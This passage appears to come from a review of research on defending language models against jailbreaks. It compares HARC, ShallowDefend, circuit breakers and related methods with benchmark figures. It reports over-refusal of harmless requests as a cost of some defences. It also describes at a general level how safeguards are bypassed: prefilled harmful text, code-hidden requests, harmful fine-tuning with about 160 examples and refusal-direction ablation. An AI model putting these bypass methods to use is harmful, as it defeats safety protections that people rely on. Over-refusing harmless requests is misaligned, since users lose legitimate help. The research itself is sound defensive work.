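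Latent Guard and the Any-Depth probe leave the model's own refusals unchanged. *HARC* instead trains the model so that the harm and refusal signals rise together on harmful requests. It targets a few late layers where the harm and refusal directions are most separate, such as layers 25 to 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Let p be the cosine similarity between an activation and the harmfulness direction at the last request token, and q the similarity to the refusal direction at the last control token. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

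harmful request: max(0, 0.5 − p) + max(0, 0.5 − q)

harmless request: max(0, p) + max(0, q)

If p = 0.3 and q = 0.1 on a harmful request, the loss is (0.5 − 0.3) + (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.6. Training lowers it by raising either signal until both reach 0.5. Training also applies a matching loss to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer. The model also learns to imitate refusals on harmful requests, while a KL penalty keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the originals.

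The researchers tested the method with four kinds of attack on 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench. They call their measure an attack success rate, but it is the average of a judge's harmfulness scores, rescaled from 0 to 1. XSTest gives the share of harmless requests refused:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: harmfulness | Llama-3.1-8B: XSTest | Qwen2.5-7B: harmfulness | Qwen2.5-7B: XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
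| No further training | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.632 | 9.1% |
| Imitating refusals | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.257 | 33.9% |
| Preference training | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.324 | 16.5% |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.133 | 2.6% |

HARC made both models safer and reduced over-refusal on XSTest. Preference training produced slightly less harmful answers in Llama but made it refuse almost half of the harmless requests.

Part of HARC's gain came from imitating refusals under the KL penalty, without any use of the two directions. On three of the attacks, that simpler training reduced the average harmfulness score from 0.492 to 0.233 in Llama and from 0.631 to 0.400 in Qwen. The full method reduced the scores further, to 0.120 in Llama and 0.173 in Qwen. Compared with the simpler training, it also reduced XSTest refusals from 6.5% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.6% to 2.6% in Qwen, so the extra safety can't be due to a general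 readiness to refuse.

This is good evidence that training on the two signals helped, but it does not show that refusal now depends on harm recognition. The loss adds a term for each signal, and neither term makes one signal depend on the other. The two directions became more similar in the trained layers, but that could be because both were trained to separate the same harmful and harmless requests. A better test would be to change the harm signal and check whether refusal follows it more closely than before.

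In larger models, the increase in over-refusal was less consistently small. In Llama-3.1-70B, the average harmfulness score fell from 0.618 to 0.064, while refusals on CoCoNot, a second test of over-refusal, rose from 2.0% to 7.4%. In Qwen2.5-72B, harmfulness fell from 0.523 to 0.148, but CoCoNot refusals rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

Training on only about 160 harmful examples also removed HARC's protection and returned Llama-3.1-8B to its original behaviour, about as many as it took to undo ordinary refusal training. The researchers suggest that changing only a small part of the model's activity limits side effects but makes the change easier to reverse. So the harm signal may survive fine-tuning even though a trained link between that signal and refusal doesn't.

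### Does an early decision have to be fragile?

Qi and colleagues saw it as a weakness that safety is concentrated in the first few words of an answer. *ShallowDefend* keeps the decision early but makes the model state it. Before each reply, the model writes one line about the user's intent and possible harm, then a line with its decision to comply or refuse. A version with an external judge adds the option of redirecting the user safely.

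The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning on conversations that spread a harmful request over several turns, mixed with an equal number of harmless conversations. They knew in advance which conversations were harmful. In the main version, a simple rule therefore rewarded the model for choosing the right label on the last turn and writing a reply. The results below compare the original models with the versions trained using this rule:

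| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, average of five tests | 59.9% → 90.4% | 46.1% → 93.4% |
| Safe replies to attacks written by people | 38.0% → 58.5% | 22.3% → 75.2% |
| Refusals on XSTest | 10.0% → 20.4% | 7.2% → 26.4% |
| Refusals on XSB, another over-refusal test | 30.0% → 54.4% | 15.6% → 56.8% |

An early decision can evidently become much more robust to pressure from users, but here the gain came with far more over-refusal. A general rise in refusal does not explain the whole gain, because another defence made Qwen refuse more on XSTest (38.4%) but gave it a lower average safety score (84.8%).

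The decision line contributed more to safety than the assessment did. When the researchers used the external judge and trained Llama without the decision line, safety fell on every test, and on human-written attacks it fell below the original model's. Training without the assessment reduced safety less but raised over-refusal, so describing the user's intent seems to help the model choose which requests to refuse.

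They also replaced the assessment and decision with fixed text ending in a chosen label, on 104 harmful final turns. Before training, models given the new format followed the label closely, with every reply safe after a label to refuse and most replies unsafe after a label to comply. After training, the models were much safer even with a label to comply, and one version of Llama was about as safe with that label as when it chose its own. In that model, the written decision therefore no longer determined whether the reply was safe, because training had also made the reply itself safer.

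The protection still weakened when the researchers supplied harmful text after a decision to refuse. A few tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama resisted for longer, but the trained Qwen was only slightly more resistant than before. An early decision can therefore withstand conversations designed to wear it down and still fail when someone can write part of the answer. The researchers also used attacks prepared in advance, so the attacker couldn't adapt to the trained model's responses.

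### Earlier defences and attackers who adapt

Earlier work also used internal signals for defence. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) proposes that many attacks work by suppressing the refusal direction, much as directional ablation does. Its method therefore removes the refusal signal on harmful requests during training and teaches the model to refuse without depending on that signal alone.

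To test the proposed mechanism, the researchers took successful prompts from four kinds of attack and reset the refusal signal to its average value on ordinary harmful requests. This blocked nearly all the attacks. But adding a refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so the reset could also block attacks that work through a different mechanism. In HARC, rewritten requests succeeded in Llama while the refusal signal was active, which is also evidence against a single explanation for all attacks.

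*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) trains a model so that harmful content shifts the model's internal activity away from its usual pattern, which disrupts the harmful answer without requiring a refusal. This worked better than monitoring the answer with harmfulness probes, although the probes also reduced successful attacks considerably. The researchers warn that the attackers in this test didn't know about the probes or try to evade them.

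Later tests found weaknesses in circuit breakers. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) reports that outside evaluators got past them with attacks written by hand. In versions trained by the *HARC* researchers, circuit breakers reduced the average harmfulness score from 0.430 to 0.120 in Llama but only from 0.632 to 0.509 in Qwen, even after adjustments for Qwen. Circuit breakers resisted fine-tuning longer than HARC, however, and partial resistance lasted until about 400 harmful examples. That fits the idea that broader changes to a model are harder to undo.

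Success against a fixed set of attacks can overstate how robust a defence is. In the *ShallowDefend* experiments, Llama with X-Boundary, which also separates harmful from harmless activity inside the model, was safe on 97.9% of conversations built from AdvBench but only 52.0% of attacks written by people. Those people may not have studied X-Boundary, so an attacker who knew how it worked might do better. The HARC paper says that tests against such attackers are necessary before anyone makes strong claims about deployment.

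### Explaining, predicting and preventing failures

The evidence that **mechanism explains past failures** is fairly good, but it covers only some of them. The persona attack in Llama is consistent with the model still recognizing harm while its refusal is suppressed, and fine-tuning that removes refusals is consistent with the harm signal surviving. Rewritten requests and requests hidden in code need other explanations. Most of the evidence also comes from signals measured after an attack had succeeded, and it is easy to explain almost any pattern after the fact.

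There is less evidence that the mechanism behind a refusal can be used to predict new failures. The clearest successful prediction is about how far into an answer a model can still recover. Qi and colleagues' recovery training used harmful openings of up to 100 tokens, so a model that had learned to recover only near the start should fail further into an answer. Zhang and colleagues found this at 500 tokens, where the recovery-trained Gemma refused only about half the time.

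HARC's analysis also implies that attacks that hide harm from the model should be the hardest to stop. Requests hidden in code were the hardest for HARC, with scores of 0.290 in Llama and 0.340 in Qwen, compared with at most 0.140 for the other attacks. But they were also the hardest for models trained only to imitate refusals, and preference training did better on them in Llama (0.157). This attack may simply be difficult. A better test would measure the harm signal on a range of new attacks and predict which will succeed before running them.

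Changing the mechanism improves robustness. The best evidence is HARC's comparison with and without training on the two directions, where the training reduced both harmful answers and over-refusal. Removing attention heads at the refusal cliff also restored refusals, but the researchers did not test that change on harmless requests. Both interventions changed the model's behaviour as well as its mechanism, so the gains might come from some other effect of the change.

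To isolate the effect of the mechanism, researchers would need models that behave alike before any attack. They could train several versions of one base model to refuse the same ordinary requests at the same rate, with one version relying on a narrow harm cue and another on broader moral content. They would use patching to check that the versions differ in this way, then test them with new attacks and the same amount of harmful fine-tuning.

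*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) has part of this design. It compares models trained by ordinary safety fine-tuning with models trained while researchers disturb their activations, and tests each by ablating refusal directions taken from both. But the two training methods can change much more than how a model represents refusal. Ablation also tests how easily someone with access to a model's activations can remove refusal, which may differ from how well refusal withstands a user who can only write prompts.
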